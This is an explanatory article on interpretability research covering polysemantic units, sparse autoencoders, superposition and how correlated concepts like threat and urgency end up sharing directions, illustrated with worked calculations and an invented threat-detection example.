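# Internal units that respond to several concepts at once, and how to separate the concepts

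## How one internal unit can respond to several concepts

Language models process text as lists of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the inside of trained models, try to work out what those numbers stand for. Many of the numbers seem to track several concepts each, where a concept is a property of the text that a person can name, such as "mentions a security threat" or "sounds urgent". This limits what anyone can learn by watching or changing a single number, and the work would be fairly easy if each number tracked only one concept.

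In an invented example, an engineer picks one unit inside a model (any single internal quantity under study) and collects the inputs on which it is most active. They all resemble "Log out now, someone is using your account", which mentions a security threat, sounds urgent, and uses the imperative form. Shell commands are a different pattern, and a careful test has to control for them. The unit could encode any one of the three concepts, a weighted mix of them, or one narrower concept that combines them, such as "warning about a hijacked account", and the list of top inputs would look the same in every case.

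A unit that responds to several concepts can be an unreliable detector for any one of them. Suppose a threat adds 0.6 to its activity, urgency adds 0.5 and an imperative adds 0.4, and an engineer sets an alarm to go off at 0.8. "Hurry up, get in the car" contains no threat but scores 0.9, so it sets off the alarm. "An outsider read the payroll files in March" calmly describes a real breach but scores only 0.6, so the alarm misses it. The engineer wouldn't discover either error from the top inputs, which contain all three concepts and score 1.5. Switching the unit off to make the model less reactive to threats would also remove whatever information it carried about urgency and grammar. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider (2026) found that silencing a whole neuron harmed other concepts and the model's general performance substantially more than editing only the range of activity associated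 with the target concept.

### Activation vectors and directions

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector and written h. A neuron is one entry in this list. If the list has m entries, h is a point in m-dimensional space, and researchers can read it along any direction as well as one entry at a time. A direction is a fixed vector w in the same space, and the dot product w·h measures how far h extends along it. Reading a neuron is the special case in which w points along one axis.

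One vector extends along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with an input showing the Matterhorn, whose activation vector might reach far along directions for "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak" together. The linear representation hypothesis turns the picture into a claim about how models work: a model's features, the properties it represents for itself, each have a direction, and the activation vector is roughly the sum of those directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes the hypothesis as a plain sum of concept vectors. For the engineer's three concepts it reads

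h = s·w_S + u·w_U + c·w_C

where s, u and c are the strengths of the threat, the urgency and the command syntax, and w_S, w_U and w_C are their directions. A real activation vector has a great many more terms, plus a remainder that fits none of them. Now let the unit read h along some direction r:

r·h = s(r·w_S) + u(r·w_U) + c(r·w_C)

For the faulty alarm, the three dot products in brackets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. In this model, a unit has a mixed response when r has a sizeable dot product with more than one concept direction.

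A layer can keep concepts separate even when each of its neurons responds to several of them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a rotation. In its example, a layer with two neurons represents threat and urgency as directions at right angles to each other but turned 45° from the neuron axes, so that w_S = (1, 1)/√2 and w_U = (−1, 1)/√2. If s and u are the strengths of threat and urgency, the first neuron holds (s − u)/√2 and the second holds (s + u)/√2, so both neurons respond to both concepts. Projecting the layer's activation vector onto w_S still gives exactly s, and projecting it onto w_U gives exactly u. The concepts look mixed only because the neuron axes don't line up with the concept directions. Separating concepts is harder when their directions overlap, as some must in superposition, where a layer stores more recoverable features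 than it has dimensions.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has good counterexamples. The language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions and has no single direction. The weak version has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and test inputs for every claim, and whether the feature is merely readable from the activation vector or the model uses it in producing its output. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activation vectors to detect a labelled concept,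 can show only that the feature is readable.

A unit may look more mixed than it is when researchers test it for concepts that differ from the ones the model uses. In one case from the survey, researchers trained linear probes on a small model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes for "black piece" versus "white piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The model represented the information linearly, but by whose piece it was rather than by color. Similarly, "mentions a security threat" may be the wrong concept to test for in a model that has a clean direction for "someone else has gained access".

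### Polysemantic units and two meanings of co-activation

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several distinct concepts, and monosemantic if it responds to one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a monosemantic neuron for the concept "blue" should be strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. Changing its value should also push the model's output towards or away from blue things. The engineer has checked only part of the first condition.

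The textbook examples of polysemantic neurons are much easier to spot than the engineer's unit. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. These hardly ever occur in the same passage, so the neuron's top inputs are obviously a mixture. The engineer's unit responds to threat, urgency and command syntax, which occur together in one short sentence, so its top inputs look alike and a reader can easily mistake the three concepts for one.

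People can also mistake a single concept for several. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for individual neurons, and warned in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* that a neuron that is hard to explain could represent many concepts, or a single one that people have no word for. Calling a unit polysemantic always involves some judgment about which concepts count as distinct.

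"Co-activation" can mean that one unit responds to several concepts or that several units are active on the same input. The engineer's unit is an example of the first, since its score of 1.5 on the account warning comes partly from the threat, partly from the tone and partly from the grammar. As an example of the second, a model might have three units that each respond to only one of these concepts. All three would fire on "Log out now, someone is using your account", because the sentence has all three properties, but there would be no concepts to separate within any unit. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses the term "feature family" for neurons that tend to activate together, and notes that they may represent different aspects of one concept or several neighbouring concepts. Knowing that units fire together therefore doesn't tell us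 whether any of them responds to more than one concept.

### The sparse autoencoder

If the neuron axes are the wrong directions to read, a researcher needs a way of finding better ones without knowing the concepts beforehand. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions. Its encoder takes an activation vector and computes a list of coefficients z:

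z = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e)

W_e is a learned matrix, b_d and b_e are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z is the activity of one latent. The decoder then builds an approximation ĥ of the original vector by adding up directions:

ĥ = b_d + z_1·d_1 + z_2·d_2 + … + z_n·d_n

Each d_i is the direction belonging to latent i, fixed at length one, and the full set of them is the dictionary. Its width n is normally much larger than the number of dimensions m. Training adjusts all of these quantities over a huge collection of activation vectors to make the following loss small, in the form that *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives for the basic design:

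loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z_1| + |z_2| + … + |z_n|)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to each latent's activity, and λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the SAE should give up to use fewer active latents. The penalty is needed because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions generally offers infinitely many ways to add up to the same h, and the penalty favours one with few active latents.

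Later designs control sparsity in other ways. A top-k SAE drops the penalty, keeps the k largest coefficients for each token and sets the others to zero. Shi and colleagues also describe BatchTopK, which applies the limit across a whole batch so that a complicated token may use more latents than a simple one, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent. For all these designs, researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active per token, which is normally k in a plain top-k SAE.

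The engineer hopes that three of the d_i will match w_S, w_U and w_C. The SAE would then output s, u and c as three separate numbers, and an alarm could monitor s alone. But the loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few latents and has no term for human concepts, so whether the learned directions are also the model's own features remains to be shown in each case. Shi and colleagues therefore call the SAE's units "latents" and keep "features" for what the model represents.

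An SAE's width, the number of latents it has, calls for the same caution because the researcher chooses it. One group has trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations, and another has trained one of 34 million on those of Claude 3 Sonnet, of which only about 12 million ever became active. These numbers describe the dictionaries, not how many features either model has. An account warning may get one latent or three depending on the SAE's width.

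### From vision neurons to dictionaries: the history up to 2023, and a recent challenge

Neurons that respond to several concepts became well known through image models. InceptionV1, an early image classifier, has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It became the standard example for the view that networks pack unrelated concepts into one unit, which makes it harder to explain a network neuron by neuron. The problem looked worse in language models. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, and only a little over 1,000 of the explanations scored 0.8 or better at accounting for what the neuron did.

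Anthropic researchers showed in small artificial networks that superposition can arise in training when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. This gave people a reason to look for the directions that represent individual features. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the company Conjecture, later tested a way to find them, using made-up activation vectors whose true features were known. A one-layer autoencoder with a sparsity penalty recovered the features, and this method was simpler than some had expected.

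Bricken and colleagues first tried to avoid the problem by training models in which very few neurons fire at a time, in the extreme case only one. The neurons stayed polysemantic, and a small calculation in their paper explains why. In their example, a model has one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A, B, C and D, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three options otherwise, for an average loss of ¾·ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Because the polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss, training a model to predict text can favor mixing concepts in a neuron even without superposition.

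They turned instead to separating the concepts after training. The model was a transformer (the standard design for language models) with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with widths from 512 to 131,072, and studied a dictionary of 4,096 latents most closely. They didn't use stronger algorithms for finding sparse dictionaries because they worried that a very powerful one might recover features the model itself can't access.

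One latent that Bricken and colleagues examined in detail responds to Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The neuron whose activity matched it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so examining neurons one at a time would have missed the Arabic feature. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a very similar latent, whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first. This is strong evidence that an SAE can isolate a single concept from neurons that respond to several. It is weaker evidence about concepts like urgency, because the researchers chose the latents they showcased for being easy to check. Arabic script is easier to check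 than a tone of voice because it has a definite set of characters. Arabic is also unlikely to appear in the same sentence as Korean, whereas urgency and threats often occur together.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) later applied SAEs to the early layers of the image model where work on this problem had started. Gorton found curve detectors that had not been apparent from single neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into more monosemantic features.

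Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who helped gather the earlier evidence, disputed it in an essay on October 15, 2026, arguing that the cat-and-car neuron had always had a single meaning, a pointed, V-shaped outline. The neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixing arises because neurons take on additional, related roles during training. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" extended to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", where the original letters no longer appear. The essay, quoted at length in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, includes a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. About 90% of neuron poles (the two ends of a neuron's range, counted separately) had one main role, often with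 minor related ones, and about 7% had two related roles.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. This objection matters most to the engineer, because a unit that mainly tracks threats but also responds somewhat to urgency could pass as having one main function and still set off false alarms. Even so, neurons look more useful than they did in 2023. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons form as sparse a set of building blocks for tracing a model's computations as SAE latents do.

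### Where a mixed response can come from

At least four causes could explain the engineer's list of account warnings, and they call for different remedies. One possibility is that the concepts share dimensions. If w_S, w_U and w_C overlap because the layer is crowded, a unit that responds to one of them also responds partly to the others. Another is that the concepts often occur together in text. Security warnings are usually urgent and often imperative, so training may have done little to make the model distinguish the three, and the engineer's sample may contain hardly any sentences with only one or two of them.

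Alternatively, the unit may respond to a combination that is itself a concept the model uses. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, suggests that a neuron responding to both "late" and "party" may be computing something about the pair, such as "fashionable". The evidence for such combinations is modest so far. When Claflin added terms for them to an SAE on a mid-sized language model, the nonlinear terms, which capture what a simple sum cannot, supplied 4.5% of the correction, and linear terms supplied the rest. Still, splitting a true composite into threat, urgency and grammar would lose the combination that the unit tracks. Distinguishing a composite from a mixture requires a factorial test, with inputs that cover every combination of the three concepts being present or absent.

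The last possible cause is the SAE itself, if the unit is one of its latents. Representing the whole account warning with a single latent needs one active latent instead of three, so training for sparsity can favour a merged latent even when the model keeps the concepts separate. An SAE with too few latents may merge correlated features (hedging), and a general latent for threats may fail to activate in exactly the cases that a more specific latent already covers (absorption).

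## Superposition: more features than dimensions

A layer with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles. If a model has to represent three features in that layer, it can drop one or store all three along overlapping directions. Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition, and it is the classic explanation of polysemantic neurons. It might also explain why the engineer's unit responds to threats, urgency and command syntax, but only if those concepts meet the explanation's assumptions.

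### Overlap and recovery

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define superposition by two conditions on a set of features. The overlap condition is that each feature's direction has a nonzero dot product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set. The recovery condition is that a single decoder, a function that takes the activation vector and estimates the value of every feature, gets each of them right to within a stated tolerance. They measure accuracy as

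R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the feature)

An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the decoder does no better than always guessing the feature's average. With a tolerance of 0.1, every feature needs an R² of at least 0.9.

The recovery condition rules out overlapping directions from which features can't be read, and the overlap condition rules out ordinary storage at right angles. Even together, the conditions don't guarantee that features outnumber dimensions, since two directions in a plane that are not quite at right angles can meet both. Shi and colleagues, who adopt the definition, therefore add a measure called the packing degree, which is the number of features that meet both conditions divided by the number of dimensions. A packing degree above 1 means the layer holds more recoverable features than dimensions.

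The definition also requires a researcher to state which decoders are allowed. A linear decoder can only take weighted sums of the entries of h and add constants. A ReLU decoder does the same and then replaces negative results with zero. Whether a feature counts as recoverable can depend on this difference, as the smallest possible example shows.

### Two features in one dimension

Let f1 and f2 be two features that are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of each other. The layer has one dimension, so it holds a single number, and it stores the features in opposite directions:

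h = f1 − f2

Shi and colleagues read f1 as ReLU(h) and f2 as ReLU(−h). With p = 0.05, the four possible inputs look like this:

| f1 | f2 | Probability | h | Decoder's estimate of (f1, f2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9025 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0475 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0475 | −1 | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The decoder is exactly right unless both features fire together. Then they cancel, so h is zero and the decoder outputs zero for both. A better decoder wouldn't help much, because h is also zero when neither feature is present.

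The squared error for each feature is 1 with probability p² and 0 otherwise, and the variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This comes to 0.947 at p = 0.05 and 0.990 at p = 0.01. A linear decoder does much worse. Its best possible R² equals the squared correlation between f1 and h, which is exactly 0.5 however rare the features are, because f1 and f2 contribute equally to the variance of h. At a tolerance of 0.1, the two features are in superposition under a ReLU decoder, but a linear decoder can't recover them. Prieto and colleagues call this non-linear superposition, and reserve "linear superposition" for features that a linear decoder can recover. A poor score on a linear probe therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the feature.

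If the layer stored only f1 and the decoder always output 0 for f2, the total squared error would average p, or 0.05. Sharing the dimension reduces this to 2p², or 0.005. In this comparison, sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below one half.

### How much the directions must overlap

A layer with more dimensions can make the overlaps smaller but can't get rid of them. For d directions of length one in m dimensions, with d greater than m, Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap:

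sum of (w_i·w_j)² over all i ≠ j ≥ d(d − m)/m

The sum counts every pair twice, once in each order. The bound follows from the d-by-d matrix of all the dot products. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself, so the diagonal adds up to d, and so do the matrix's eigenvalues. At most m of the eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions all lie in m dimensions. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal, at d/m each, so the total is at least m(d/m)² = d²/m. The diagonal contributes d to this total, so the sum over pairs is at least d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m.

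For five directions in two dimensions, the bound is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5, and a regular pentagon reaches it. Each direction is 72° from two of the others, with a squared overlap of about 0.095, and 144° from the remaining two, with a squared overlap of about 0.655. These squared overlaps sum to 1.5 per direction and 7.5 in all. Other arrangements can distribute the overlap differently among the features, but none can have a lower total.

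In a large layer, the total overlap is spread over so many pairs of features that each overlap can be tiny. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the average squared overlap need only be about 0.0009, which corresponds to a typical dot product of 0.03, or an angle of roughly 88°. If we fix a small limit on how much any two directions may overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

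### Why sparsity makes overlap affordable

The bound covers only the geometry. The errors that result also depend on which features are active together. Reading feature i along its own direction gives

w_i·h = f_i + sum of f_j(w_i·w_j) over all j ≠ i

where the sum is the interference. Take the layer with 10,000 features and suppose that every feature is active at strength 1, with overlaps that are positive as often as negative. The squared overlaps with one feature add up to about 9, so its interference would typically be around 3, three times the size of the signal. If only ten other features are active, the interference is typically around 0.1. An active feature then reads somewhere near 1 and an inactive one near 0, and a cutoff between them will usually tell them apart. The directions are the same in both cases, but in the sparse case most of them contribute nothing to h.

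A ReLU decoder improves on this by removing negative interference on inactive features. Adding a small negative offset also removes weak positive interference, but it shrinks the estimates for active features.

Only a limited number of features can be active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper et al., 2026) illustrates this with colors. It places red, green and blue at 120° to one another in a plane, so three features share two dimensions. Each color has its own point if no color contains more than two of the three, but when all three can be present, different colors can land on the same point. For example, a dark red (one third red, no green or blue) shares a point with a salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue), and white (all three at full strength) shares a point with black.

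They also prove how many features can be active at once and still be identified when features are simply on or off and the decoder is a linear map followed by an offset and a ReLU. If the directions all overlap equally and as little as possible, the decoder can identify every set of active features up to a size on the order of √m. If the active features are chosen at random and the directions are well spread, it can identify many more with high probability, on the order of m/log d. Ignoring constant factors, a layer with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features could have about 30 active at once in the worst case and about 100 in the random case. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that works for every combination of k active features needs a width nearly proportional to k², while a decoder that searches for the few active features behind each h can work with a width proportional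 to k, apart from a logarithmic factor.

### Toy models with independent features

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used small networks to test whether training finds such arrangements, which the mathematics alone does not show. The networks received artificial features, each of which was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. Each network compressed the features x into fewer dimensions as h = Wx and was trained to reconstruct them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The training loss weighted each feature's squared error by an importance that the researchers chose.

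In one experiment, the network had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all the features were always active, the network stored the five most important at right angles and ignored the others. As the researchers made the features sparser, the network stored more of them along overlapping directions, beginning with the less important ones. At first these formed opposite pairs, like f1 and f2 in the one-dimensional example. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions, because the added interference outweighed the benefit.

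Elhage and colleagues explain why opposite directions are such a good solution for sparse, independent features by splitting the loss according to how many features are active. If each feature is active with a small probability p, the terms for inputs with k active features carry a factor of p^k, so inputs with two or more active features contribute little. Inputs with one active feature therefore matter most, and on those the ReLU sets negative interference to zero, so it doesn't add to the loss.

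The networks also switched abruptly between solutions. With two features and one dimension, a small change in sparsity or importance could move a feature from being absent to sharing the dimension, or from sharing it to having it alone. Five equally important features in two dimensions formed the regular pentagon when each was active 5% of the time. The researchers suspected that such neat shapes were at least partly a quirk of the toy model, and they were very unsure what would generalize to real networks.

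Some evidence comes from real language models. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, predicted that when a model stores all its features with overlaps, the squared overlaps and the model's loss should both shrink in inverse proportion to the model's width. Four families of open models fit this prediction well. But Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis treats each token as a feature and measures overlaps only in the final part of the model, which turns activation vectors into predictions for the next token. It leaves out the intermediate layers, where an engineer would look for urgency or threats. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis, and notes that SAEs can recover interpretable features even without superposition.

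### Mixed neurons without superposition

A polysemantic neuron isn't enough to establish superposition, because a neuron can respond to several features for other reasons. The simplest is a rotated basis, as in the two-neuron layer from the previous section. That layer fails the overlap condition because its two directions are at right angles. Rotating a set of directions changes what every neuron responds to but doesn't change the dot products between the directions, which is a good reason to define superposition by directions rather than neurons.

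Whether a rotated basis is likely depends on where the unit is. In the main toy model of Elhage and colleagues, rotating all the columns of W together doesn't change the network's output, so nothing in training favors lining features up with the axes. The same holds for a transformer's residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its results. If the engineer's unit is one entry of that vector, a mixed response is unsurprising. But a transformer's MLP blocks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives the axes a special role and creates some incentive for features to align with them.

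Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that a neuron can come to respond to several features by accident, even when there are enough neurons to give every feature its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity. Weights are random before training, so one neuron may happen to be the best match for two unrelated features, say dogs and airplanes. If training also rewards sparse activity, each feature tends to concentrate in the neuron that matched it best at the start, so both may end up in the same one. Noise in the neurons can have a similar effect.

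An earlier report on the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, estimates how often this happens. With n features and m neurons, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1/m chance of starting out with the same best neuron. In half of those cases, the two features have weights of the same sign, so they interfere and at least one is pushed out of the neuron. In the other half, the signs are opposite, so the output ReLU removes the interference and the neuron keeps both features. This predicts about n²/4m polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, the formula gives about 64 polysemantic neurons in a network with 256 neurons and four in one with 4,096. Experiments across that range agreed with it fairly well.

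The fix depends on the cause of the mixing. If a layer without special axes is in superposition, giving it as many dimensions as there are features can remove the need for overlap. Incidental mixing persists until the number of neurons is roughly the square of the number of features, or about 65,000 neurons for 256 features. The report suggests a less demanding remedy, applied during training, which is to duplicate a mixed neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights, and train further in the hope that each copy takes over one feature.

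The main weakness of the experiment is that its training inputs contained only one feature at a time. One reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes appeared together. The researchers agreed that the result depended on this choice, but thought it fairly realistic because most unrelated features seldom co-occur. That defense is much weaker for threats and urgency, which often occur together. The engineer's unit also becomes more active for all three of its concepts, whereas the shared neurons in this experiment responded in opposite directions to their two features.

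A neuron may also look mixed because the computation calls for it. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a small network that multiplies two numbers, x and y. A natural way to do this uses the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

so the network's neurons respond to x + y and x − y. Someone who tests them by varying x and y separately will find that they respond to both, although there are only two quantities and two dimensions. Shared vocabulary can be misleading as well. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that inputs which seem to express different concepts may activate a neuron because they contain the same word form. The engineer should check, for instance, whether the unit is just responding to the word "account".

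Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from the alternatives. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* predicts that superposition causes a substantial fraction, and it does not demonstrate the alternatives in real models.

### The standard argument, and why the engineer's unit doesn't fit it

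The usual case for superposition as the cause of mixed units runs as follows:

1. A model can predict text better if it represents a great many features.
2. Each layer has far fewer dimensions than there are useful features.
3. Any two of those features rarely occur on the same input.
4. Sharing dimensions therefore gains a lot and costs little, so training produces overlapping directions, and single units respond to several features.

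The claim that a model represents many features is plausible but hard to check. Text certainly has an enormous number of properties, but that doesn't settle how many of them a model represents. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical model with 10,000 dimensions that represents only ten of the 10 million features in its environment. Such a model would not need superposition, and a suitable rotation would separate all ten features. A real model's number of dimensions is easy to look up, but nobody knows how many features it represents, so the two are hard to compare.

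It is safe to assume that most pairs of unrelated features, such as Korean text and HTTP requests, rarely occur together, so a neuron can respond to both with little risk of confusion. Threats, urgency and command syntax are more likely to occur together. As an invented example, suppose 5% of sentences mention a security threat and 5% sound urgent. If the two were independent, one threat in twenty would be urgent, and 0.25% of sentences would have both properties. If 60% of threats are urgent instead, 3% of all sentences have both.

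A model can store the two concepts in one dimension as h = s − u, where s and u are 1 if the sentence has the property and 0 if not. The ReLU decoder then misses both concepts in 3% of sentences, and the R² for each falls from 0.947 to 1 − 0.03/0.0475, or about 0.37. The total squared error is 0.06, compared with 0.05 for a model that stores only threats. In this example, sharing the dimension is worse than storing only threats once more than half of the threats are urgent.

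These concepts fail the condition of rare co-occurrence even though only 3% of sentences contain both. Most sentences contain neither, and ignoring a feature does no harm when it is absent. The harm from sharing therefore has to be judged on the sentences in which a concept appears, and in 60% of those the other concept also appears and cancels it.

The problem is more obvious with command syntax as a third concept. If the model placed the three concepts at 120° to one another in a plane, like red, green and blue on a color wheel, they would cancel whenever all three were equally strong. The kind of sentence that tops the engineer's list, such as "Log out now, someone is using your account", would then get the same activation vector as a sentence with none of the three properties.

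By the standard argument, a threat feature should share its dimensions with a feature that rarely occurs with it, such as one for recipes. This argument fits the neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests much better than it fits the engineer's unit. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that occurred together tended to be at right angles when the model had enough dimensions.

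Crowding in the layer may still contribute to the unit's response, since the three directions could overlap somewhat, along with thousands of others. But crowding and rare co-occurrence don't explain why these particular concepts share a unit. Their frequent appearance together is a more promising explanation. Prieto and colleagues found that overlap between correlated features can help a network reconstruct them, rather than being noise it has to filter out. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derives mixing in SAE latents from frequent co-occurrence, whereas the standard argument assumes rare co-occurrence.

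## Correlation: concepts that occur together in text

Two concepts that often occur together would often cancel if a layer stored them in opposite directions, so storing them along the same direction can reduce the error. In the earlier invented text, 5% of sentences mention a threat, 5% sound urgent and 60% of the threats are urgent. If a layer with one dimension stores h = s + u, a decoder that outputs h/2 for each concept is exactly right when a sentence has both properties or neither. For the 4% of sentences that have just one, it outputs one half for both concepts. The total squared error is therefore 0.04 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.02, compared with 0.06 for opposite directions.

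If the concepts were independent, the same choice would be a bad one, as the total squared errors show:

| What the dimension stores | Independent concepts | 60% of threats urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat only, with urgency estimated from it | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| Both, in opposite directions | 0.005 | 0.060 |
| Both, in the same direction | 0.048 | 0.020 |

The two concepts in the right-hand column have a correlation of about 0.58, and some real text comes close to that. *Phishing Codebook* (2024) reports urgency cues in 35% of about 500 phishing emails. Roughly 80% of the urgent emails also contained threatening language, and 64% of the threatening ones were urgent, which gives a correlation of about 0.53. Ordinary text may well differ, because phishers write to frighten and hurry people, and a threat to block someone's account is not quite the same as a mention of a security threat. The evidence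 for command syntax is thinner. *Cross-model evaluation of phishing detectors against LLM-generated emails* counts imperatives as a marker of urgency and calls to action, but that is a choice about what to measure, not a measured correlation.

### One dimension for three concepts

Suppose that threat, urgency and command syntax each have a variance of 1, and that every pair has a correlation of 0.6. Let s, u and c be their strengths, measured from their averages. If the decoder is linear, the best single quantity to store is the first principal component, the weighted sum (with squared weights adding up to 1) that varies most across the data. Here it is

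t = (s + u + c)/√3

The variance of t is the leading eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which has 1 on the diagonal and 0.6 everywhere else. This eigenvalue is 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2, and the other two are 0.4 each. The best linear estimate of any of the three concepts from t is their average, t/√3 = (s + u + c)/3. It explains 2.2/3, or 73%, of each concept's variance.

The layer could instead use the dimension for threats alone. The dimension would then hold all of the variance of s, but a decoder could predict u and c only through their correlation with s, which explains 0.6² = 36% of the variance of each. The average over the three is 57%. For any correlation r, sharing the dimension explains (1 + 2r)/3 of the variance on average, and using it for a single concept explains (1 + 2r²)/3, so sharing is better whenever r is between 0 and 1.

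A second dimension for the three concepts would help much less, adding only 0.4 to the explained variance. Using that dimension for an unrelated concept with a variance of 1 would add 1. If dimensions are scarce and the layer has many unrelated concepts to store, the most efficient linear solution keeps what the three concepts have in common and drops their differences. It therefore loses all of s − u, which an engineer would need to tell a threat from mere urgency.

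This calculation doesn't account for what a nonlinear decoder can do with sparse features. Elhage and colleagues studied features that always switched on together in toy networks with a ReLU. When there wasn't enough room to place the features at right angles, training put them close together, so that they interfered positively. With even less room, the network stored only (a + b)/√2 for a pair of features a and b, and lost (a − b)/√2. In one experiment with three such pairs in two dimensions, very sparse features formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the researchers made the features less sparse, each pair gradually merged into one direction. Correlated features can therefore range from having similar directions to sharing a single one, and correlation alone doesn't determine where in that range a model ends up.

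### Word lists with known features

The correlations in those toy networks were artificial. Prieto and colleagues wanted correlations from real text while still knowing the true features, so they trained autoencoders on data showing which words appear together in Wikipedia articles. They took the articles from WikiText-103, removed common function words, and kept the 10,000 most frequent words that remained. Each of the about 1.6 million training samples covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones marking whether each word appears. Each word is one feature, so they could measure how well a network had stored it.

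The autoencoder has the same form as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. It compresses the list f into m numbers, and its estimate for word i is

f̂_i = ReLU(‖w_i‖² f_i + sum of (w_i·w_j) f_j over all j ≠ i + b_i)

The first term is the signal from the word itself, and the sum is the interference from the other words in the passage. In the standard account, the signal alone should reproduce f_i, and the ReLU and the offset b_i filter out the interference. Prieto and colleagues show that interference can instead help reproduce f_i, which they call constructive interference.

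The three concepts in the shared dimension t make this easy to see. Each has a weight of 1/√3, so every squared length and every dot product is 1/3, and the estimate for the threat is

s/3 + u/3 + c/3

Only the first third is signal, but if the sentence is "Log out now, someone is using your account" and all three concepts are equally strong, interference from urgency and command syntax supplies exactly the missing two thirds. More generally, if the features are so correlated that all their variation fits into m dimensions, a linear autoencoder reconstructs them perfectly, and the interference on each feature equals (1 − ‖w_i‖²) f_i. Real text meets this condition only approximately, so some harmful interference remains and a ReLU is still useful.

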